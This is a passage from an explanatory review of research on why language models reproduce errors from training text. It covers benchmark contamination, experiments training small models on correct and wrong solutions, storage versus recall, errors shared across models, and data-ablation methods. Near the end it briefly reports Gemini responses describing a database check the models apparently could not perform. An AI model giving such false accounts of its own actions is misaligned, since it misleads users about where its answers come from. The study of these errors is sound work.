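TruthfulQA's 817 questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) looked for this problem in MMLU, a public benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to their subjects indirectly, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. They did not test TruthfulQA, but accuracy could also fall there if the questions were reworded. A model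 might know the answers to those questions and still repeat other myths.

Gapminder, which works on public misconceptions about the world, has a different test. Its *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes 365 questions about global issues, each asked in 108 ways. The phrasing can change a model's answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly put North America's share of the world's waste at around 14% when asked for an explanation in three steps, but chose 42% when asked for text for a museum poster. According to *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a teaching page from the school WAB, chatbots far outperformed people on Gapminder's questions in early 2025 but still showed some misconceptions.

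Post-training may have corrected many of these myths in chatbots, so their scores don't show what a model learns from prediction alone when its training text contains both the myth and the truth.

### Mathematics with right and wrong solutions

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems with written solutions. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would assign 50% of the probability to the correct solutions. A higher share would suggest that the model favors the truth.

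The wrong solutions came in two kinds. Random errors change one step in a plausible but unpredictable way, so $6x + 15 - 4x$ might become $2x + 11$. Coherent errors apply the same false rule every time. If the rule expands $a(b + c)$ as $ab + c$, for example, $3(2x + 5)$ always becomes $6x + 5$.

Krestnikov released the study in March 2026 and later revised it substantially. The original version reported a strong preference for correct solutions when the errors were random, and none when they were coherent. Its explanation was that a model can compress one set of correct rules but has to memorise unrelated errors one by one. The revision showed that the original test, which compared each correct solution with a single wrong one, exaggerates the preference.

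### Why pairwise tests overstate a preference for truth

Suppose a problem has ten equally likely wrong answers, and the model can't predict which one the text will contain. If it matches the frequencies, it gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong answer 5%. Compared with any single wrong answer, the correct one looks ten times as likely, although the model has no preference for the truth. With $n$ equally likely wrong answers, the correct answer's share of the probability in such a comparison is

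$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5/n} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Possible wrong answers | Probability of each | Correct answer's share against one | How often the correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| 2 | 25% | 67% | Always |
| 10 | 5% | 91% | Always |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99% | Always |

The correct answer can be a model's most probable answer even when most of the probability is on wrong ones. Suppose wrong solutions outnumber correct ones by four to one and are spread evenly over ten answers. A model that matches these proportions gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and each wrong answer 8%. The correct answer is the most probable, but a model that sampled its answers would still be wrong 80% of the time.

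Krestnikov's revision avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem. By this measure, when the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer, a preference of about 9 points over the 50% baseline. When the correct answer was compared with only the wrong answer in the text, its share was 77.6%, and it was more probable in 87.4% of comparisons. These pairwise results are about 28 and 37 points above the baseline.

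The smaller models' shares were below 50%: 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 31.6% at 12 million and 44.1% at 26 million. These low shares don't mean that the models preferred errors, because weak models give some probability to wrong answers whatever their training data. In a related experiment, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions gave them a 64.1% share, compared with 99.7% for an 86-million-parameter model. This weakness could hide a small preference for the truth in the smaller models.

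Krestnikov also tested a corpus in which each problem comes with either a correct or a wrong solution, but not both. The result at 86 million parameters was nearly the same, 59.4%. With this corpus, the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters.

### Consistent errors are not filtered out

When the errors followed one false rule, the correct solutions got 43.5–48.8% of the probability in the main experiment, depending on model size. Most of this apparent slight preference for the false rule comes from the false solutions being shorter, by about 0.6 characters on average. An imperfect model loses a little probability at every character, so the longer solution ends up with less. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was 46.7–49.3%, and in the other corpus it was 49.3–49.9%.

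When a model has no preference for either the true or the false rule, it favors the one that appears more often in its training text. The smallest models favored the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. These pairwise figures are reliable because each problem has only one possible false answer.

### The withdrawn compression argument

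If models favor correct answers because false ones are harder to compress, this tendency should strengthen as the false system becomes more complicated. Krestnikov tested this by generating the errors from several false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, the proportion of comparisons in which the smallest models favored the correct answer rose from 79% to 90%, but the correct answer's share of the total probability fell from 47.8% to 38.7%.

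A second experiment varied how many constants a model would need to store in order to reproduce the false rule. These are the results at 86 million parameters:

| Constants in the false rule | Correct share against one wrong answer | Correct share against all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

In both experiments, the pairwise measure rose because the model became less able to predict which wrong answer would appear. The model's overall preference for the truth did not grow, so Krestnikov withdrew the claim that this preference depends on how long a description the false system needs.

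The first row of the table is also an exception to the finding about coherent errors. By that finding, models should fail to filter out one false rule with one constant, but the correct answer's share was 55.6%, and 57.5–63.0% in the smaller models. Krestnikov built this rule differently from the others and doesn't know which difference matters. It is safest to conclude only that models usually fail to filter out a consistent false rule.

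### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov then varied how predictable the wrong answers were. In one version, the program picked the wrong answer to a multiplication problem at random from a set of possibilities. In another, the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined how far off the wrong answer was. For example, the answer might be 7 too high whenever that number ended in 3. A model can learn this pattern. Other versions used the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn.

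| How the program chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From the sum of two or three last digits | 49% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters also assigned more than half of the probability to the correct answer when the errors were random, and less than half when the last digit determined the errors.

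A share of 43.4% doesn't mean that the model had adopted the false answer, since it may just have been less sure of the correct one. When compared only with the wrong answer that the last digit selects, the correct answer still had about 65% of the probability. Taken at face value, these averages imply that the model gave roughly 43% to the correct answer, 23% to the selected wrong answer and 33% to the other wrong answers. The two versions also used different problems, so one set could have been easier to learn. The experiment is decent evidence that predictability matters, but it doesn't show that models favor a predictable falsehood over the truth.

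### Scattered errors can cancel

How much false text harms a model's answers depends partly on whether the false statements agree with each other. Suppose 100 passages give a person's year of birth, and only 30 are right. If the other 70 are spread evenly over 14 different years, each wrong year appears five times. A model that matches these frequencies assigns a probability of 30% to the correct year and 5% to each wrong one, so greedy decoding outputs the correct year. If all 70 passages give the same wrong year, greedy decoding outputs that year instead. Sampling gives a wrong year 70% of the time in both cases. Scattered errors therefore do less harm only when the model outputs its most probable answer, and this requires no preference for the truth.

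Krestnikov's models followed this pattern. With greedy decoding, 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors, but only 35.5% after training on coherent errors. Some of this gap could arise because random errors split their probability among different wrong answers.

A modest preference for the truth also remained when random errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that matched the frequencies in its training text would give the correct answer 20%. The models gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

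He also tested ordinary prose by replacing names, places and dates in Wikipedia paragraphs. When the same replacement appeared throughout the text, the models preferred the original paragraph in only 46–49% of comparisons, so they did not filter out the false version. With random replacements they preferred the original in about 70%, but this is weak evidence that they favored the truth. A paragraph can have thousands of possible random replacements, so even a model with no preference for the truth would pick the original in nearly every comparison.

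### From small models to the web

Production models are far larger than any of these, and Krestnikov makes no claims about them. The preference for truth may also depend on a model's design. Against random errors, a GPT-2 model with 413 million parameters gave the correct answer only 51.2% of the time, while a newer design of almost the same size gave it 56.8% of the time.

Mathematics is also unusual because a model can learn to multiply and then work out an answer it has never seen, which gives correct solutions an advantage over random mistakes. No rule produces a person's birthplace, so there is less reason to expect the same advantage for such facts.

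However, real text contains clues that these problems lack. A model may learn that medical journals and joke websites differ in reliability, and larger models might reject some falsehoods by reasoning before they answer. But a superstition, a widely copied directory or state-coordinated media can put the same false claim in thousands of documents, and these errors don't cancel out.

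## Do larger models and step-by-step reasoning remove these errors?

A larger model can store more of its training text, and a model that reasons step by step can check its first answer against other things it has learned. Whether either helps depends on what caused the error.

A model can give the same wrong answer because it never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but a stronger association overrides it, or because it can recognise the right answer when shown it but fails to produce it. In an example from Ganesh and colleagues, a model consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model had learned about Colvin.

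### Facts that models store but can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the missing name or date and had it fill in the rest. They then asked four questions about the fact without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig and, in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

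GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning, and still failed on 11–12% with it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, but recall failures became more common.

Without reasoning, recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited.

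The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall, because a model counted as storing a fact if it passed either of two tests, but as recalling it only if it answered all four questions correctly. The passage may also contain hints, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked at the probabilities behind wrong answers. In one case, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the model split about 49% of the probability among three tokens that could start it, "Saint", "St" and "C". Greedy decoding chose a wrong answer starting with "Mos" because that token had 31%, more than any of the three.

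Possible first tokens of the correct answer had at least 20% of the probability in 16% of the errors made by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and in 47% of those made by one with 70 billion. However, most of these errors began with a suitable token and then went wrong, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". That is weak evidence that the model knew the answer, since many names begin with "Adam". Errors that met the 20% threshold but began with a wrong token rose from 3.3% to 10.2% of all errors.

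In errors of this second kind, the probability of the wrong first token rose with model size from 0.33 to 0.49 in the post-trained Llama models, but stayed near 0.30 in base models.

### Inference misalignment

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which introduced the idea of shortcut keys, is also the source of ScientistQA, the questions that Tong and colleagues used in their masking experiment. It describes many errors as inference misalignment, a mismatch between the answer that the prompt supports and the answer that learned associations favor. Its main theorem resembles the equation that Tong and colleagues use, but leaves out how strongly the question is tied to each association:

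$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_w}{\pi_r} \times \frac{c_w}{c_r}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_r$ are the training frequencies of the associations behind the wrong and right answers, and $c_w$ and $c_r$ are the probabilities that these associations produce their answers. The question doesn't appear in the result because the proof assumes that the prompt's details favor neither answer. The theorem therefore describes what happens when a model ignores the decisive clue, but doesn't show how often models do so.

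ScientistQA has 2,925 questions. Each gives a description that fits two similar scientists, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. The researchers also asked the model about this fact for each scientist separately, to check whether it knew the answer. All tools, including web search, were off.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
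| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 2.6% |

More reasoning helped Claude most where it already knew the facts. Errors of that kind fell from 14.5% of all questions to 2.3%, while its other errors fell from 9.4% to 4.0%. But GPT-5.2 improved only slightly and Gemini got slightly worse. (Gemini also helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable.)

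When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could compare the scientists when given the information.

A preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors, because every model did better on the 61.3% of questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers suggest that narrower associations, such as those between a scientist and an award, cause the errors. They couldn't inspect the training data, so their results don't establish that frequency caused the errors.

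A second set of 500 questions puts the decisive information in the prompt. The question that motivated the set asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates on the set ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Models can therefore follow a common association even when the prompt contains the evidence they need.

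### Recognising an answer before producing it

Models often judge a proposed answer more accurately than they produce one, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tried to trace this gap to training data. They invented 150 facts, including that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, then trained eight open models on ten wordings of each fact and tested the models after every pass through the text.

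The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. More training usually closed this gap, but further training on unrelated facts reopened it because the ability to produce the answers collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

Davidson and colleagues then replaced the answers in the training text with new ones. The models switched to the new answers but accepted both old and new as correct, since the text contained no statement that the old ones were wrong. A correction can therefore change what a model outputs without making it reject the original claim. These experiments used post-trained models and short, clear sentences, so pretraining on ordinary text may work differently.

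The training data of commercial models is secret, so researchers used a fact's publicity as a rough measure of how much the models had been exposed to it. They asked about stock market prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

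Guessing explains part of this difference, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never produces a correct score. If the model knew some scores and guessed on the rest, an average of 84% would mean that it recognised about 68% of them, which is still more than the 50% it could produce.

### What reasoning adds to recall

Reasoning can help even when a question has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. On a corrected subset of SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6% without reasoning and 27.9% with it. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it still scored 26.2%, so most of the gain on a single attempt came from extra computation.

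The content of the reasoning mattered more when the model had many attempts. The model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but it succeeded after listing the earlier kings. Giving it related facts like these, with statements of the answer removed, also helped when reasoning was off.

However, the facts in a model's reasoning come from the model itself and can be false. The final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

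How much reasoning helps also depends on whether the model has stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of those the model hadn't stored.

Davidson and colleagues found almost no benefit from raising reasoning effort from low to medium. GPT 5.4's score for producing answers stayed at 45%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 65% to 64%. This is compatible with the other results because the study compared two levels of reasoning instead of turning it on and off. There are also few related facts that could lead a model to a basketball score. With more effort, GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept true statements but slightly worse at rejecting false ones.

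Models may also reason less effectively about facts than about mathematics. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of factual questions but didn't help on mathematics.

The best current models answer far more factual questions correctly than those of a year ago. When the knowledge benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) appeared, only three frontier models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% accuracy with maximum reasoning effort and 77% at a lower setting. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy was strongly related to size among open-weight models.

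A more accurate model isn't always more likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5, at 67.2% against 65.4%. But it attempted an answer on 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. Gemini 4 Carbon now has the lowest rate on this measure, at 4%.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

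Different models often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that the remaining errors are systematic. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

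*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. If two models are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

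$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used probes to read the judgments of 15 open models on true and false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim. This is because, if each model is wrong 25% of the time, that drop in correlation reduces joint errors only from 13.0% to 11.1%.

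However, different models' errors overlap only partly. In *HalluScore* (2026), the overlap in questions answered wrongly was 65.8% between two DeepSeek models and 69.8% between two Qwen models. GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%. This measure counts errors on the same question even if the models gave different wrong answers.

The format of the question also matters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models on the same science questions in two formats. For some questions, no model could write a correct answer, but in multiple choice at least one model answered almost every question correctly. With 67 models and four options, random guessing would almost always give at least one of them the right answer, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the models recognised answers they couldn't produce.

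### Why models might agree on a wrong answer

Models from different developers may make the same errors because developers collect much of the same public text, so their models can absorb the same myths, omissions and associations. Similar methods could also contribute, for example if post-training rewards guessing or models share a preference for answer options in certain positions.

Models also learn from other models. Davidson and colleagues note that Gemma 3 trained on the outputs of an undisclosed larger model, and that the smaller Qwen 3 models learned from larger ones in their family. An error could spread this way to a model whose developer never used the text that caused it. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no public explanation for the match.

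Some apparent shared errors come from flawed tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question whose answer key lists B, although every model chose D. If the key is wrong, accurate models will appear to share an error. Models can also fail on the same hard questions without sharing a false belief. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both wrong on the same question more often than chance would predict in all three topics studied, but older events were harder for both models.

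These explanations predict similar results, and the studies don't distinguish between them. If models from different companies make the same error, it is less likely to come from one company's tuning. That is still possible, though, because the other models could have learned the error from the outputs of that company's model.

### When the model has no contrary evidence

Scale helps when the training text contains the right answer but a smaller model failed to learn it, as with the colors of familiar objects. Reasoning helps when the model has learned something that contradicts its first answer. Neither can supply a fact that the training text never contained. If the only source for a writer's birthplace is a copied directory that has it wrong, a larger model may learn the mistake more reliably, and reasoning may retrieve other claims from the same directory. Abstaining may then be the best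 response, but a model has little basis for abstaining without some sign that the directory is wrong.

These studies mostly count right and wrong answers without checking whether the remaining errors lean in a predictable direction.

When a model can search the web, its answer may come from a page it has just read instead of its weights. Search can provide missing evidence, but it can also return the same false claim the model learned in training. To study what a model learned in training, researchers have to turn search off and confirm that it is off. Davidson and colleagues saw responses from Gemini models that described checking a database, although, as far as the researchers knew, the models had no web access.

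## What can be shown by changing the training text and retraining?

Word counts can suggest why a model makes an error, but several possible causes usually vary together. Researchers can separate them by changing one in the training text, retraining the model and comparing the result with a matched control, a method called counterfactual data ablation. Tong and colleagues did this on a small scale by varying how often sentences linked invented people to institutions.

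### How an ablation works

Suppose a model often gives France as the birthplace of Belgian writers, and an investigator suspects a widely copied directory that lists them as French. The test has six steps:

1. Write down a prediction. Without the directory, the model should answer "France" for fewer Belgian writers.
2. Find the text, including reworded copies of the directory.
3. Remove it, correct it or add more of it.
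4. Train one model on the changed text and another on the original, with the same settings.
5. Train a third model on text that has lost the same amount of unrelated material, because a model with less text may get worse at everything.
6. Repeat the training with several seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the text.

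Suppose the models trained on the original text answer "France" for 60% of the writers, those trained without some unrelated text do so for 59%, and those trained without the directory do so for 35%. The directory then accounts for about 24 percentage points, and something else, perhaps the writers' French-sounding names, explains the rest.

Whether a gap like this could be due to chance depends on how much the runs vary. If the scores of runs on identical text have a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap between two single runs has a standard error of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2 points. With five runs on each text, the standard error of the gap between the averages falls to $3\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 1.9. A gap of 5 points would therefore be fairly convincing with five runs on each text, but not with one.

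For a stricter test, the investigator could change "French" to "Dutch" throughout the directory and predict that the model's wrong answers will name the Netherlands instead of France. If they do, the directory affects which wrong answer the model gives as well as how often it is wrong.

### A worked example in Persian

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took an English model with 572 million parameters and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixed with some English to reduce forgetting. The model could then answer some factual questions in Persian. It might have learned those facts from the Persian text, carried them over from English, or guessed from clues such as a person's name. If the Persian text was the source, removing its sentences about a subject should lower the model's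 accuracy on that subject.

The researchers chose 500 facts (for example, that Albert Einstein died in Princeton) and trained a separate model for each way of changing the Persian text. To test a model on a fact, they completed a sentence with the correct answer and with four similar wrong ones, and took the most probable version as the model's answer. For an Iranian's birthplace, for example, the wrong answers were other major Iranian cities.

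| Change to the Persian text | Tokens removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| Sentences naming both subject and answer removed | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% |

The random removal took out almost as much text as the removal of the subjects, but it spared every sentence that mentioned any of the test's subjects or answers, and accuracy barely changed. Accuracy in English also stayed between 51.6% and 54.2% in all five models, so the removals did not damage the models in general. Removing text about the subjects therefore caused most or all of the 14-point drop.

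Sentences that named both the subject and the answer accounted for only 6.6 of those points. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model also learned from wider context, such as a page that names Einstein in one sentence and Princeton in the next. An investigator who deleted only the sentences containing both names would have underestimated the effect of the Persian text by more than half.

The model still scored 32.4% in Persian after every sentence about the subjects was removed, compared with 26.0% for the original English model. Knowledge carried over from English probably explains part of the difference. After the removal, the model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it did not. For the original English model, these figures were 27.5% and 24.1%, so the larger gap after the removal doesn't simply reflect some facts being easier than others.

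The score also depends on how the wrong answers are chosen. When the researchers drew them at random from the answers to similar questions, the model trained without any text about the subjects scored 42.4% instead of 32.4%. An Iranian name can be enough to rule out Paris and Tokyo, but not to choose between Shiraz and Isfahan. Wrong answers that are easy to rule out can therefore make a model appear to have retained a fact when it is only using a group pattern.

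The last row of the table is harder to explain. The neutral sentences kept the subjects' names in the text without giving any of the facts, yet accuracy was lower than when the names were missing. Oji and colleagues suggest that the repeated sentences may have weakened what the model had learned in English, or that duplicated text is harmful in itself. Under either explanation, the replacement sentences lowered accuracy in addition to any effect of removing the facts.

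The study trained only one model per condition, so it can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. With 500 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 3 points from the choice of questions alone. The 14-point drop is much larger than this error, but the 4-point gap between removing and replacing sentences is only slightly larger.

### Rewriting one stretch of pretraining

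Retraining a large model from the beginning is expensive. To reduce the cost, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, started from a saved copy of a partly trained model, changed the next stretch of training text, and reran the training on only that stretch. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose developers publish the training text, its order and the saved copies.

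The researchers chose test questions about facts that the model first answered correctly at the end of a given stretch of training and continued to answer correctly later. They then matched training documents to those questions. Before retraining, they replaced the matching documents with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length, so the amount of text stayed the same.

Replacing every document that named both the subject and the answer changed 0.5–4.7% of the documents and lowered accuracy on those facts. But accuracy was still 31–67 points higher than always giving the most common answer for each type of question would score. Replacing every document that named either one completely prevented learning of those facts, but changed 17–44% of the documents. In both cases, accuracy on all other facts changed very little, which is evidence that the replacements didn't damage learning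 in general.

For questions that don't reduce to two names, the researchers used a search method to find the 1,000 most relevant documents per question. These are the results with BM25, a standard form of keyword search, averaged over three runs:

| Questions | Model size | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, relevant documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% |
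| MMLU (academic subjects) | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% |
| SciQ (science) | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% |

Always choosing the most common answer position would score 25–28%, so the models still learned many of the answers without these documents.

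The researchers selected only questions that the original run had answered correctly. When they repeated the run with the same starting point and the same text in the same order, the models got 10–22% of these questions wrong, as the column for the original text shows. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the variation to tiny differences in how the computation is spread across processors. Without this repeat, an investigator would have blamed the missing documents for this part of the drop too.

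In the reverse experiment, they moved relevant documents forward from a later stretch of training to see whether the model would learn the answers earlier. For the larger model, this raised accuracy on SciQ from 11.9% to 59.4%. In one case, with the smaller model and a different search method on OpenBookQA, accuracy went from 15.2% to 13.6%, which is well within the variation between runs. Adding relevant documents therefore makes learning more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and removing them doesn't always prevent it.

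This is enough to call the documents a cause under Nadkarni and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a cause measurably change the behavior. The documents need not be the only cause, and removing them need not reduce accuracy to zero.

Imperfect matching may explain some of what remained. In a sample of the matched documents, GPT-5 classified between 10% and 61% as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the questions and the search method. The models had also been trained on earlier text, which the researchers left unchanged.

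One of their experiments comes closer to a systematic error. They used sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and asked the model which person the pronoun referred to. They selected cases in which the model was right when the pronoun's gender fitted the stereotype for the profession and wrong when it didn't. They then swapped the gender of the pronouns in training documents that mentioned those professions. This edit changed less than 1% of the tokens and narrowed the gap between the two cases for both model sizes and for both male and female stereotypes.

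The other experiments count right answers, so they are better evidence about what a model needs in order to learn a fact than about why one wrong answer is more common than the others.

### Does the effect last?

The retrained stretches in *Rewriting History* lasted 150 or 500 steps, and an effect visible at that point may not survive the rest of training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured whether the effect of a single passage lasted. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, using eight seeds and four versions of the text. At step 200 of 9,536, they inserted a 194-token passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented person, a string of random characters, or nothing. Models with the same seed were identical up to that step.

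Fifty steps later, for all eight seeds, the models that had read the passage about one person predicted it better than the models that had read about the other. The improvement averaged 0.039 for the passage about the invented person and 0.044 for the one about the real person, in the same logarithmic units as the training loss. An improvement of 0.04 makes each token about 4% more probable. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference for either passage.

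The evidence of fading is stronger for the invented person. For that passage, the final test could reliably detect a difference of 0.025, which is smaller than the original effect. For the real person, it could reliably detect only differences of 0.079 or more, so it might have missed the original effect even if it had not faded.

Removing one document and finding no change at the end of training doesn't show that documents of that kind are harmless. If a false claim appears in thousands of documents throughout training, each one can renew the claim's effect on the model.

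### Indirect evidence

A model can learn something that no single document states. Suppose an investigator deletes every sentence that gives a writer's birthplace. The remaining text may still mention that the writer went to school in Lyon, wrote in French and had a French surname. These clues can lead the model to the right birthplace or to a wrong one.

In filtered-corpus training, linguists remove every example of a grammatical pattern from the training text and test whether the model learns it anyway. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises several such experiments. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which combine "a" with a plural noun. Models still learned to accept these phrases, because the text contained related constructions. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed examples of a range of patterns from a small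 Wikipedia corpus and also concluded that models generalise from indirect evidence.

Dai and colleagues (2026) then estimated which sentences outside the filtered set had most influenced the model on 15 grammatical patterns. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size.

Language models don't always learn a rule from text that only implies it. Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted made-up words into the training text, in sentences that either showed a grammatical rule directly or only implied it. The models learned from the direct examples but failed to generalise from the indirect ones.

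There is similar evidence for facts, although a grammar rule applies to many sentences and a birthplace to only one person. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Christoph and colleagues (2025) found that models could recall some facts even when no training document contained both the subject and the answer. They attributed this to some answers being common overall and to what the models had learned from related facts.

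A failed ablation is therefore ambiguous. If the model still answers "France" after the directory is removed, the directory may have had no effect, or other text may have been enough to produce the same answer. Two sources can also each be sufficient, in which case the error would disappear only if both were removed.

### Estimating the effect from existing counts

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid retraining in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022). They used only an existing model and counts from its training text to estimate what would happen if that text were different.

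One of their questions was whether a model tends to give the answer that shares the most sentences with the subject. For each subject, they compared this top answer with the runner-up. But a top answer usually shares more sentences with the subject in absolute terms, and the researchers wanted to separate the effect of being first from the effect of a high count. They therefore sorted the pairs into bands by count, compared top answers with runners-up within each band, and averaged the results:

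$$P(\text{output} \mid do(\text{top})) = \sum_c P(\text{output} \mid \text{top}, c)\,P(c)$$

Here $c$ is the band, and $P(c)$ is the share of all pairs that fall in it. The *do* means that someone intervenes to make the answer the top one, rather than just observing cases where it already is.

An invented example with two bands shows why this matters. The model outputs the top answer 20% of the time and the runner-up 10% of the time in the low band, compared with 60% and 40% in the high band. If 80% of top answers but only 20% of runners-up are in the high band, the raw averages are 52% and 16%, a gap of 36 points. Each band contains half of all pairs, so the adjusted gap is the average of the two within-band gaps, 10 and 20 points, which is 15 points. More than half of the raw gap came from the difference in counts.

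Elazar and colleagues estimated three effects for two sizes of BERT:

| What the training text contains | Effect on BERT-base | Effect on BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| The answer shares the most sentences with the subject | 18.5 points | 19.8 points |
| The answer appears most often with the wording of the question | 12.4 points | 9.3 points |
| The complete sentence appears in the text | 3.0 points | 4.1 points |

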